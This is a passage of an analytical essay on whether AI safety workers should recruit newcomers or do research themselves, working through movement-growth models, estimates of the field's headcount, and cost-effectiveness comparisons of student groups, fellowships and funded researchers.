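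The value of a recruit depends heavily on how large the movement eventually becomes. Cotton-Barratt calculates that each recruit is worth only about 2.5 years if the movement stops at 20,000 people, but 2,500 years if it reaches ten million. Suppose the AI safety field has 1,100 people and gains 400 a year. An extra recruit is then worth about two years of work if the field stops at 2,000 people, ten years if it stops at 5,000, and 47 years if it reaches 20,000. If a deadline comes before growth stops, we can use the field's size at the deadline instead.

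These estimates are probably too high. Cotton-Barratt warns that counting new members exaggerates the benefit, probably by less than a factor of ten, unless the recruiter also makes more people aware of the movement. Signing up ten people who were about to join leaves fewer people ready to join, and somebody then has to replace them. In a 2017 foreword, he adds that larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling a movement's size may produce much less than double the value. He thinks the ideal community for some problems might be quite small, with most of the people best placed to contribute and few others.

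The formula also takes the eventual size as fixed. If early recruits can change it, the effect may be much larger, and it can be negative. In another of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a movement of 10,000 is on course to reach a million. A controversial campaign would bring in 300 people and put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. At the current size, 1% is 100 people, fewer than the campaign brings in, but at the eventual size it is 10,000. Over the twenty years after growth stops, the movement loses more than twice as much work from the campaign as it gains.

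Cotton-Barratt therefore thinks that a young movement should usually care at least as much about what people think of it as about how many have heard of it. To show how much attitudes could matter, he imagines a population of about a billion whose attitudes follow a bell curve. If only people at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join, the movement will have 72,000 members. If the threshold falls to 3.7, it will gain another 35,000.

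This makes the conduct of early recruits more important to a recruiter than v suggests. A recruit who does careful work and treats critics fairly may make the field attractive to people they never meet. Another might bring in three friends but put off a whole department of able researchers, and would still look better in any count of onward recruits.

### How fast the AI safety field is growing

McAleese estimated that 400 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research and 100 on other work such as policy and advocacy. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated about 400. By September 2025, McAleese's count was 1,100, about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

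These totals imply growth of about 40% a year. But when McAleese fitted curves to his latest data, he got only 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

Both methods have known errors, probably in opposite directions. The latest count includes organisations that the 2022 count missed, so comparing the totals exaggerates growth. The fitted curves probably understate it, because they assume that every organisation has always had its current number of staff. For example, they include 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. A commenter who was around in 2015 thought the resulting total of about 50 people for that year was too high and would have guessed at most 30. The true growth rate may well be between the two estimates.

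Another commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, sometimes by a lot. The commenter calculated that, if the pattern continues, the field today could be 50–100% larger than McAleese's count. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from the change of method, which raises the figures for earlier years but not for the current one.

More recent counts are hard to compare with McAleese's because they define the field differently. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimated that "only a few thousand people" were working on the most important challenges from AI, which seems to be a broader category than his. Olson's rough count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) found about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according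 to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15 technical staff and ten others a few months earlier. OpenAI can hardly have hired that many safety researchers so quickly, so most of the difference must come from how the two counts define safety staff.

The capabilities field may be growing just as fast. One of McAleese's commenters put its growth at more like 30–40% a year.

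### Why growth does not reveal v

Growth of 40% a year does not by itself show that recruits bring in many others. Newcomers may also have come because of the news, a new grant programme or a company's decision to hire a safety team. Suppose that recruits bring in others three years after they join, and that nobody leaves. At 40% growth, each year's intake is 2.7 times as large as the intake three years earlier, so v would be 2.7 only if earlier recruits brought in all the newcomers.

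| Share of newcomers whom earlier recruits brought in | v | Total per recruit at 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 | No limit |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| A quarter | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| A tenth | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

The same growth rate fits every row. Cotton-Barratt notes that his model works only if a movement's members drive most of its growth. If an outside cause drives it, such as a new technology or a political event, adding members today may have a much smaller long-term effect. AI safety's growth has obvious outside causes, such as the news events that prompted many of Kairos's applicants.

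Even a perfectly measured average v could mislead a recruiter. Imagine a field with 950 researchers who bring in 0.1 people each over their careers, and 50 full-time recruiters who bring in four each. The average is about 0.3, but a recruit who becomes an ordinary researcher will bring in only 0.1, so a recruiter who used the average would expect three times too many. Somebody who persuades a talented organiser to join could reasonably expect four.

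For most recruits, it seems sensible to assume a modest v, perhaps 0.1 to 0.5 (a guess), and treat onward recruitment as a bonus of up to about 40%. A higher figure needs evidence about the particular recruit, such as a record of starting groups that other people join.

### If recruiting always beat research

The multiplier argument defeats itself if everyone follows it forever. If recruiting is better than research, it should be better for each recruit too, who should then recruit someone else instead of doing research. The field would keep growing but produce no research, and the recruits' research was what made recruiting valuable.

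This regress objection refutes the claim that recruiting is *always* better than doing research directly, but it doesn't show that recruiting is worse now. Cotton-Barratt considers it obvious that movement growth can't always beat direct work, yet still thinks growth may be very important for young movements.

Toby Ord answered a version of the objection in comments on Wage's post, which Tomasik quotes. Ord finds nothing paradoxical in recruiting people to recruit others, and he compares a new movement to Google. Google's founders could have spent all their time writing code, but they did better to spend some of it hiring programmers and some hiring people to do the hiring.

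Ord also denies that the argument describes a pyramid scheme. In a pyramid scheme, members profit from the people below them, and many of the last to join lose out because the population is finite. A recruiter for AI safety takes nothing from the recruit. Late recruits will still find it harder to recruit others, but they lose nothing by this because they can do research instead.

He accepts part of the objection. He thinks the movement would achieve little lasting growth if people joined only to recruit others, even if it promised to start direct work later. In his view, it would be much more convincing if it spent a large part of its time, "maybe half", on direct work.

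A group can grow more slowly when more of its members recruit, because outsiders are less impressed by a group that does little research. Suppose a group has 100 members. If 50 do research and the other 50 each recruit 0.5 people a year, the group gains 25 recruits and does 50 person-years of research in a year. If only ten do research and the other 90 each recruit 0.2 people a year, it gains 18 recruits and does ten person-years of research.

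In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought that a lack of credible direct work was holding back interest in reducing existential risk. He thought that doing such work, and setting an agenda for more of it, was among the best ways to attract people. By contrast, more research on global poverty would do little for growth, because charities in that area already had proven methods. A researcher who picks a project to attract people should choose one that shows outsiders the problem is tractable, even if another project would reduce the risk more in the short term.

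This point is probably weaker now than it was then. A student in 2026 can read thousands of safety papers, so one more is unlikely to decide whether the field looks credible. The point may still apply to new or neglected topics in AI safety, where a single convincing result could show that there is something to work on.

### When to stop recruiting

The regress ends if everybody knows when to switch from recruiting to research. Suppose T years remain before research stops mattering. Let x be the number of recruits a full-time recruiter adds each year, adjusted for influence, quality and the kind of work the recruits do. In the formula for M, x is k × c × q × g.

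A researcher who works for one more day produces one day of research. A recruiter produces x recruits per year, and each of them can do research for the remaining T years, so a day of recruiting leads to x × T days of research. Recruiting is therefore better as long as x × T is more than one, or

T > 1/x.

When T falls to 1/x, the recruiter should switch to research. If recruits need D years of training, they have only T − D useful years, and the recruiter should switch when T falls to 1/x + D.

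| Recruiter | Adjusted recruits per year (x) | Years left when they should switch | With two years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser with eight entrants a year, cautious inputs | 0.96 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Wage's recruiter, naive inputs | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Someone who adds one recruit in ten years | 0.1 | 10 | 12 |
| Wage's recruiter, cautious inputs | 0.06 | 17 | 19 |

Onward recruitment doesn't change these thresholds if the recruits are as good at recruiting as the recruiter. They follow the same rule, so anybody who joins just as the recruiter switches to research goes straight into research too. Before the switch, onward recruitment makes recruiting more valuable. With four years left, x = 0.5 and no training, everyone should recruit for two years and then do research for two. Each original member becomes a group of 2.7 people, who do 5.4 years of research in total, compared with four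 if the member had only done research.

The same rule is plainly bad advice when ten years are left. Everyone would recruit for the first eight years, the field would grow 55-fold, from 1,100 people to about 60,000, and nobody would do any research until the last two years. The recruiters would run out of suitable people long before the eight years were up, so x would fall and they should switch to research earlier. A field with no research to show would also struggle to attract anyone, and would have no experienced researchers to train the newcomers. Even 60,000 people couldn't rush research that has to be done step by step.

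If there is no fixed deadline and research loses value at a continuous rate r, a researcher's whole future is worth 1/r years of work today, so recruiting is better when x is greater than r. At r = 0.2, the organiser should recruit, and so should Wage's recruiter on the naive inputs. On the cautious inputs, Wage's recruiter should not, however much time is left.

But if x stays above r, recruiting is better every year, and the regress returns. It ends when the field saturates. As the field reaches the people most open to joining, each recruiter finds fewer recruits, and once x falls below r, research becomes the better choice. A recruiter with no deadline in mind should therefore track how many good recruits they are adding and go back to research when the number drops too low.

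Sempere's unfinished draft *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (2020) covers a more general version of this problem, in which a movement also has to allocate money. It plots results over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years, which is far more time than most AI safety researchers expect to have.

The simple rule is easier to use when the deadline is near. Suppose the organiser with eight entrants a year expects a deadline in three years, and recruits need one year of training. The organiser should switch to research when about two years are left, after nearly one more year of recruiting. If the deadline were five years away, the organiser could recruit for nearly three more years.

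## What published cost models say about recruiting and funding research

The organiser with eight entrants a year is a made-up example, but funders and recruiters have published similar estimates. In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was hiring full-time organisers for student groups at top universities. CEA's *A huge opportunity for impact* predicted that the best organisers would each help around ten people a year into careers in some of the most impactful jobs. CEA also cited a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours that one such person creates millions of dollars of value a year.

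A footnote gives an example with $2 million of value per person per year, 40-year careers and a 20% discount rate. The total for ten people is about $80 million, which is right if they all start after one year:

10 × $2 million × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁴⁰) ≈ $80 million.

CEA said the true figure was lower, because some of the ten would have found such careers anyway. It thought correcting for this would reduce the impact "several-fold", but did not make the correction.

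The $2 million doesn't affect the comparison for someone choosing between organising and doing one of these jobs, though it looks like the weakest number here. If their own work would also be worth $2 million a year, the value cancels out and M is 80/2, or 40. With the cautious values for influence, quality and type of work, M is 4.8.

The number of recruits matters much more. CEA believed top campuses were then producing eight to ten such people a year, and it wanted a team of full-time staff at each. If three organisers shared the credit for ten people, M would fall to 1.6. CEA also counted people who went to work on global poverty or factory farming, so M would be lower still for an organiser who cared only about AI safety. CEA later closed the programme but still thought the case for this work was very strong.

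### Measuring research in QARYs

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building nonprofit, commissioned a much more detailed model. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares paying researchers directly with several ways of recruiting students. It measures both in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs.

One QARY is a year of full-time work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist does the work now, at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

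A professor's year counts as ten scientist years, and an engineer's or PhD student's year counts as a tenth of a scientist year. Research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Topics that CAIS considers of limited relevance to safety count as zero.

For each participant, the modellers add up the research over the 60 years after the programme starts:

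QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × w(t) dt

where

- s is the weight for the type of job, averaged over the jobs the participant might get;
- a is ability, relative to the average machine-learning researcher;
- h is the share of a full working year spent on research;
- r is the relevance of the topic;
- p is productivity relative to the participant's peak;
- d is the discount for research done later;
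- w is the chance that the participant still works in AI.

They do this twice, with and without the programme. The difference is the programme's benefit, which corresponds to c in the formula for M. Dividing the benefit by the cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1 million.

Their simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would start in two years and work until year 60. Without the programme, they would all have worked on topics assigned zero value. If we ignore discounting and the other adjustments, each participant adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The programme therefore adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million, because it spends $1 million per expected scientist and each scientist works for 58 years.

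### How the student group's figure changes

The modellers then applied more realistic assumptions to each programme. One was an expensive student group with a budget of $350,000 at a top university, similar to the AI safety groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford.

| Assumptions added | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost and number of students | 180 | 520 |
| Chances of getting each type of research job | 170 | 470 |
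| Ability and research topic | 980 | 2,800 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and discounting | 50 | 140 |

At 1.16 QARYs each, the 180 in the top row implies about 155 students, so the group spends roughly $2,300 on each one.

Replacing the flat 2% with estimates of students' job prospects hardly changes the result, but also accounting for researchers' ability and topic makes it six times as high. Most of the increase comes from topic, because the modellers gave the group's undergraduates about average ability and its PhD students about 1.5 times the average, which is too little to explain a sixfold rise. They must have expected the group to move future researchers towards topics that CAIS rates well above adversarial robustness.

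The last set of assumptions removes 95% of the benefit, mainly because most of the research happens years later and loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. The other student programmes lose even more, because they have no PhD students who can start soon. The final figure is about a third of a QARY per student.

### Recruiting programmes and funded researchers

The modellers compared the student programmes with two grants. One pays a research scientist to work on trojans for a year, and the other pays a PhD student to work on them for five years.

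| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funded scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funded PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Neither recruiting nor direct funding is better in general. The stipends do twice as well as the funded scientist, but the Atlas Fellowship does far worse than either grant. Atlas was a ten-day programme for high-school students that included a scholarship. It spent nearly $80,000 per participant, if we count participants the same way as for the student group. It also had aims beyond technical AI safety, which the model leaves out.

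The modellers assume that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic that counts ten times as much. That would make 100 QARYs in a year, but small reductions for discounting and productivity lower this to 84. They assume the same ability and topic for the PhD student, but count a student's year as a tenth of a scientist's and put productivity midway through the degree at about half its later peak.

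A companion model covers events for people who already do machine-learning research. It gives 390 QARYs per $1 million for a prize competition, 3,300 for a workshop and 29,000 for a social event at NeurIPS, a leading conference. The NeurIPS event cost only $5,200 for around 300 guests, and the model estimates that it produced 150 QARYs.

That is half a QARY per guest, more than the student group adds per student. The estimate rests on a guess that one evening slightly changes what guests work on for years afterwards, and some of the guests are professors, who count tenfold. If the true effect were a hundredth as large, the social would still produce 290 QARYs per $1 million, more than the funded scientist, but it would add only 1.5 QARYs in total. Nobody can spend $1 million on socials at one conference, so a very high figure for a tiny event is a poor guide to what a larger budget would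 achieve.

### How far to trust the ranking

The modellers describe their inputs as "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". Most came from practitioners or CAIS staff after brief thought, and the modellers then adjusted them to fit together. The Atlas organisers were too busy to supply any, so the modellers leaned towards optimism about Atlas, which still came last.

Varying fixed costs about threefold, or the chance of getting a research job by about a third, changed each programme's cost-effectiveness by less than a factor of three. But the modellers point out that switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. A recruiter who thinks trojans research is no better than adversarial robustness would need to divide the scientist's figure by ten and revise the figures for students who would go on to do such research.

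The comparison also favours the funded scientist by assuming they are ten times as able as the average. On the illustrative log-normal distribution used earlier (σ = 1), only about one researcher in 400 is that able. A scientist of average ability would produce 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, which would make the student group about eight times as cost-effective. Even a scientist eight times as able as the average would be slightly less cost-effective than the group, at 134 QARYs per $1 million. The gap between the scientist's 170 and the group's 140 is therefore much too small to show which is the better use of money.

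A reader of the published code found every ability setting equal to one and asked where the tenfold figure came from, but nobody replied under the post. The 84 must include the tenfold figure, because the scientist could not otherwise get close to 100 QARYs in a year. Still, it is worrying that a reader could not find such an important assumption in the code.

The modellers also assumed that, without the grant, the scientist would have worked on something of no value to safety. If the scientist would have found other money for the same research, the grant adds almost nothing. On the other hand, they counted no benefit after the funding ends. A scientist who kept working on trojans for years afterwards would in effect be a recruit, and the grant would look much better.

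### What a year of someone's time is worth

Results per dollar are useful to a funder, but someone deciding whether to recruit needs to know what a year of their own work would produce. The scientist's year of research (84 QARYs) is worth more than the student group's total output (50 QARYs), while the PhD student's five years (8.7 QARYs) are worth far less.

The following calculation turns these results into multipliers. It assumes that either one full-time organiser runs the group for a year or three share the work equally, and it leaves out what else the group's money could have bought.

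| Recruiter's alternative | QARYs given up in a year | M with one organiser | M with three organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist, ten times average ability | 84 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Scientist of average ability, same topic | 8.4 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| PhD student, ten times average ability | 1.7 | 29 | 9.6 |

So the same group is a poor use of an outstanding scientist's year and a very good use of an average scientist's.

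The PhD student's 29 counts only the research lost during that year, which is misleading. Suppose the student has three years left, and organising delays the rest of their career by a year. The modellers value the average PhD graduate at 0.67 of a scientist. With multipliers of ten for ability and ten for topic, that is 67 QARYs a year, and the whole career after graduation has a present value of about 150 QARYs. A year's delay loses a fifth of that, or about 31. M falls to 1.5 with one organiser and to 0.5 with three.

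A very talented student should therefore be wary of recruiting full-time if it means graduating later. The loss is much smaller for a student who can organise without delaying the degree or who would be an average researcher.

### What AI Safety Camp paid for a new researcher

The 2023 model depends on guesses about what students will do over decades. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research, instead examines what participants had already done. The camp puts newcomers into research teams with a mentor, usually for a few weeks.

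Holton and Yagudin tracked 101 people from three online camps. After the camp, 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp project. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction.

In a survey, four of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the overall share is 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin settled on an estimate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

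They calculated the cost for 100 participants, with a budget of either $60,000 or $300,000.

| Share who become researchers because of the camp | Cost per new researcher, $60,000 camp | Cost per new researcher, $300,000 camp |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |

The last row is an addition that uses their lowest survey figure. Their own headline range is $12,000–30,000.

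The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's two directors had attended the camp, though Holton worked independently. Holton had expected nearly everyone to be heading into AI safety already and was surprised to find several clear exceptions. But the assessment has no comparison group, so some of the eight might have published without the camp. Publishing also doesn't guarantee a career.

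Holton and Yagudin compared this with their rough estimate that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, pays about $80,000 to support a researcher for a year. Holton guessed that producing new researchers was the better use of money. That guess is convincing if a university or company then pays the recruit's salary, because the funder gets the later research for free.

The multiplier argument is less convincing if the same funder has to pay for both the recruiting and the research. Suppose recruiting someone costs $30,000 and they then need $80,000 a year for five years, a total of $430,000. The funder could have supported an existing researcher for five years for $400,000, so the recruit has to be at least 7.5% better than that researcher to justify the extra $30,000. The recruit may not be that much better if good applicants are already going unfunded, but if the funder has money left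 over and nobody good to give it to, recruiting is clearly the better choice.

In the comments, one author tried converting the result into QARYs. Ten years of research for $30,000 gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Another commenter replied that ten years was too many, since at a 20% discount rate even an endless career is worth only five years. The author recalculated with 4.5 years and assumed that half the recruits would become scientists, which gave about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before they start would halve that to about 38.

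That would put the camp close to the funded PhD student and well below the funded scientist. However, the choice of topic affects this comparison more than anything Arb measured. The conversion gives the recruits' topic a weight of one and the funded researchers' topic, trojans, a weight of ten. If the recruits also worked on trojans, the camp would produce about 380 QARYs per $1 million and rank above both grants.

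Cost per new researcher will understate what MATS achieves, because the program mainly aims to speed up people's progress. A comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024) implies that one more place in a cohort costs roughly $20,000–25,000. If 80% of fellows enter the field and MATS caused 30% of those entries, the cost is about $83,000–104,000 per new researcher, several times the camp's headline figure.

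### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

No later published model seems to put recruiting and research on a common scale. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public cost-effectiveness figures for AI safety charities, like those GiveWell publishes for global health charities. Respondents mostly explained why there were so few: readers would disagree about the inputs, small changes to the inputs would greatly change the results, estimates go out of date quickly, and large funders have little incentive to publish theirs.

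One attempt from that year, *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, set out to evaluate organisations but produced a way of classifying them, without any ratings. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025), Julian Hazell, who had seen Open Philanthropy's internal numbers, calls the cost-effectiveness of talent development programmes "often excellent". He says the returns surprised him but gives no figures. His view deserves some weight because he had access to the data, but outsiders can't check the assumptions behind it.

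Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated that good channels produce 150–300 minutes of viewing per dollar, after adjusting for the audience and the message. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy about ten minutes per dollar. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

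The same data allow a crude estimate of cost per recruit. Abramovitch estimated that Robert Miles's videos cost about $1 million over ten years, and three people told him they work in AI safety because of the videos, which works out to about $330,000 per recruit. The true cost is probably much lower, because he asked only about 50 people which channels they watched, but some of the three might have entered the field anyway.

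A newer model, in Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026), estimates the value of an extra researcher. Its example is a student who graduates in 2029 and has 3.6 working years before human-level AI arrives. Hazem assumes that beginners produce 30% as much as the average researcher for two years and 70% after that, for a total of about 1.7 average researcher-years. With a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job, the student adds about half an average researcher-year on average.

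Hazem didn't compare this with recruiting, but the figures allow a comparison. If a recruiter is responsible for 30% of each such student's entry, the recruiter adds about 0.15 years of research per student and needs six or seven students a year to match an average researcher. The organiser with eight entrants would have an M of about 1.2. Hazem has since admitted errors in the inputs, including a human-level AI forecast that turned out not to exist, so the 3.6 years is best read as an example of a short timeline.

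A higher discount rate would weaken the case for recruiting in the 2023 ranking, and earlier start dates would strengthen it. The modellers thought a rate of 30% was plausible, and shorter timelines make it more so. Raising the rate from 20% to 30% lowers the value of the funded scientist's year by only about 6%, but the value of a recruit who starts in three years and never leaves falls from 2.3 years' worth of research to just under 1.0. A recruit who starts after one year is worth 2.0 even at the higher rate, and the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* suggested that many can start that soon.

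If both changes are right, they nearly cancel out, and the student group and the funded scientist remain about as close as they were in 2023. If the recruits are slower, the scientist comes out well ahead.

Buck Shlegeris was similarly uncertain, though he didn't use a model. In an interview for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he described MATS and his own organisation, Redwood, as two different approaches to getting more technical safety research done. Although he had chosen Redwood's approach himself, he thought MATS looked "at the very least competitive" and found it very unclear which had worked better.

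## Who should recruit, and how much research they should keep doing

The last of the six premises is that the research a recruiter gives up is worth less than the research the recruits add. For one person, this depends on how good they are at recruiting and at research. For the field, it also depends on who else could do each job.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose Ana and Ben both work on AI safety, and Ana is better at both research and recruiting. In a year, she can do four units of research or bring in six recruits, while Ben can do one unit of research or bring in three recruits.

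Even so, if the field wants three recruits this year, Ben should find them. Ana would need only six months, but she would give up two units of research. Ben would need the whole year and give up one unit. He has a *comparative advantage* in recruiting, which means he gives up less research per recruit.

Whether either of them should recruit at all depends on how much research a recruit adds, after allowing for influence, quality and the other factors in the formula for M.

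| Research each recruit adds | Ana's M | Ben's M | Who should recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 units | 0.38 | 0.75 | Neither |
| 0.5 units | 0.75 | 1.5 | Ben |
| 1 unit | 1.5 | 3 | Both |

In this table, Ana and Ben each recruit if their own multiplier is above one, so neither needs to know anything about the other. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* similarly argues that comparative advantage matters when people coordinate closely to fill a limited number of positions, and that otherwise they should do whatever has the most impact at the margin.

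When positions are limited, though, it can be a mistake to choose the person who gives up the least research per recruit. Suppose that a fellowship has one post for an organiser, that whoever doesn't take it does research, and that each recruit adds two units of research. If Ana takes the post, her six recruits add 12 units and Ben's own research adds 1, for a total of 13. If Ben takes it, his three recruits add 6 units and Ana's own research adds 4, for a total of 10. Ana should take the post, even though she gives up twice as much research per recruit, because Ben has no spare time to recruit more people. Choosing a director for a large programme is probably more like this than like the textbook case.

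People also confuse their comparative advantage with what they are best at. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* borrows an example from a textbook by the economist Greg Mankiw, in which the basketball player LeBron James would give up $30,000 from a television commercial if he mowed a lawn instead. The post adds that James should film the commercial even if he were the best in the world at mowing lawns and only one of many celebrities who film commercials. Similarly, someone who ranks higher among researchers than among organisers may do more good as an organiser.

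Another mistake is to compare oneself with friends or colleagues instead of the wider movement. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes somebody whose friends all start new projects and are much better at it. This person may still be well suited to that work, because few people in the wider movement are both able and willing to do it. A researcher who shares an office with several founders could easily make the same mistake.

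### Bergal's advice to people taking research jobs

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal thinks that many of the "marginal hires" at larger research and policy organisations could found a field-building organisation, or join one early and help set its strategy, and would do more good that way. A marginal hire is someone the organisation would not have taken on if it had slightly fewer posts. The organisations she lists include Apollo, Redwood, METR, RAND, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams. This is her judgement, as she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

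The word "marginal" matters here because the research that the field loses depends on who would take the job instead. Suppose someone has an M of 0.8, which on its own would keep them in research. If they turned down the research job, the employer would hire someone 90% as good, but the field-building employer would have to settle for someone half as good. Taking the research job then adds only 0.1 years of research, while taking the field-building job adds 0.4, so this person should recruit even though their multiplier is below one.

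Some evidence suggests that good field-builders are harder to replace. 80,000 Hours reports that the leaders it spoke to broadly agreed that many people in direct roles should be doing field-building, and that good field-builders are very hard to hire. IAPS, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of a policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it was hiring someone to help run it. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, expect about 300 people to go through non-research fellowships this year, compared with about 2,000 in research fellowships.

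Prestige may explain part of the shortage. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Shlegeris writes that many people in AI safety undervalue multiplier work, which makes MATS less prestigious and makes it harder for MATS to hire. In the post, Kidd says that mentor applications to MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. He concludes that training programmes and founders are the main constraint.

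Bergal's advice suits a capable newcomer much better than a senior researcher, who is harder to replace. The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed were short of people who could supervise juniors. Researchers willing to mentor a fellow for three months seem easier to find than ones who can look after a new employee for years. If the replacement in the example were only 30% as good, taking the research job would add 0.7 years, and the person should stay in research.

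When Bergal put her claim to Shlegeris, he said he didn't know how many of these hires had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it. That uncertainty seems to be the main weakness in her claim, because she wants people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at explaining the subject, and a research organisation may hire someone with none of these qualities. If a new programme has an M of 4 when it succeeds and zero when it fails, the founder needs a one-in-four chance of success to break even.

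The ability needed may be less rare than the word "founder" suggests. Bergal finds that programmes and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good, whereas most people who write or make videos should expect to reach few people. Shlegeris remarked that any rule of thumb that advised against joining MATS early has turned out badly. He is right, but MATS is one of the field's great successes, and people rarely discuss the programmes that closed after a year.

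A commenter on Bergal's post suggested insuring people against failure. A funder would promise $2,000–5,000 a month for five years to anyone who tried field-building, failed and couldn't find another decent job. The commenter expected to pay out very little, because most people good enough to attract such an offer could go back to their old kind of work. 80,000 Hours is more cautious and says people generally find it easier to move from direct work to field-building than the other way. This is a reason for someone who is undecided to start with research.

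Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Bergal that people do too little field-building, but he thinks it complements research and would put more weight on working researchers doing some of it. Shlegeris also encourages Redwood's staff to take part. Advice to do some field-building alongside research is much easier to accept than advice to change careers.

### What the funder's view is worth

Bergal's job gives her a reason to want more founders, since her team can only fund organisations that somebody starts. She also learns things from the job that most researchers don't know, such as which good projects nobody has proposed. She has made technical safety grants too, so she isn't judging research entirely from outside. But the dispute is over the research that a particular hire would otherwise have done, which she can't observe.

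She also asked for the opinions of four people who know field-building well but don't work on it, including Shlegeris and Greenblatt. Julian Hazell would move "a decent number" of people from research and policy roles into capacity-building. Trevor Levin, who also works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, endorsed the whole post and said that many projects need a founder or a couple more great hires.

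So well-informed people outside her team share at least the direction of her view. But two of the four are her colleagues, the other two work at the same organisation, and she chose all of them. It would be more informative to ask managers at METR or GovAI how much they would have lost if their last three hires had gone elsewhere.

### How long a strong researcher should recruit

By contrast, Carey's *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* suggests rough limits on how long students should recruit, a full-time month for some and a year for others.

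An invented example shows why one researcher might recruit for a month and another for a year. Suppose the first month of recruiting produces 12 months of average research, the second produces six, the third four, and the *t*-th 12/*t*. An average researcher should recruit for 12 months, after which another month of recruiting would produce less than a month of average research. A researcher four times as productive should stop after three months, or after one if they are also only a third as good at recruiting.

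In this example, the gap between a month and a year requires a twelvefold difference in the ratio of recruiting ability to research ability. A brilliant student who knows few people and a sociable one with average research prospects could easily differ that much. Two typical students would probably differ much less, so their limits should be closer together.

Carey based his limits on his own experience of persuading friends, and he warns that the best estimates may change over time. These limits seem sensible for a student who recruits in the same way. They apply less to the staff of a fellowship, who can advertise to strangers and run out of candidates much more slowly.

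### Whether recruiters need research experience

If the strongest researchers mostly stay in research, people with less research experience will do most of the recruiting. Some critics think this harms the field. One argued in 2026 that field-builders should first try to become researchers themselves, perhaps by spending six months on an unusual idea, and that anyone planning an incubator should start an organisation themselves before helping others start one.

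The critic argues this because much of what newcomers need to know is hard to learn without doing research, such as what to do when a project fails or how to keep working on an idea that colleagues don't yet understand. The critic had met people who finished an introductory course expecting a clear route into research and then got stuck. A field-builder who has never been in that position can't help them much. A newcomer who gets bad advice loses a year, and the field-builder may never hear about it.

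A similar argument took place in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Habryka thinks MATS's biggest problem is that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher, which makes the programme harder to steer. Another commenter wrote that multiplier effects are "easy to overestimate", because recruits tend to slip from an important problem to an easier but useless one. If so, a recruiter who can't tell the two problems apart will still count those recruits as successes.

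A third commenter pointed out that an ordinary start-up learns from its customers whether its product is good, while an AI safety nonprofit hears mostly from funders, AI companies and people whose approval carries prestige. Its founders therefore need judgement of their own, or they will drift towards whatever these groups reward.

Kidd disagreed with much of this. He thinks people learn to found organisations mainly by doing it, and that field-building and advocacy groups don't need founders with research skills. MATS relies heavily on a committee of experts to choose its mentors. When Kidd first approached Neel Nanda about mentoring, Nanda had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd knew, little mentoring experience. Kidd now considers him one of the field's most impactful mentors.

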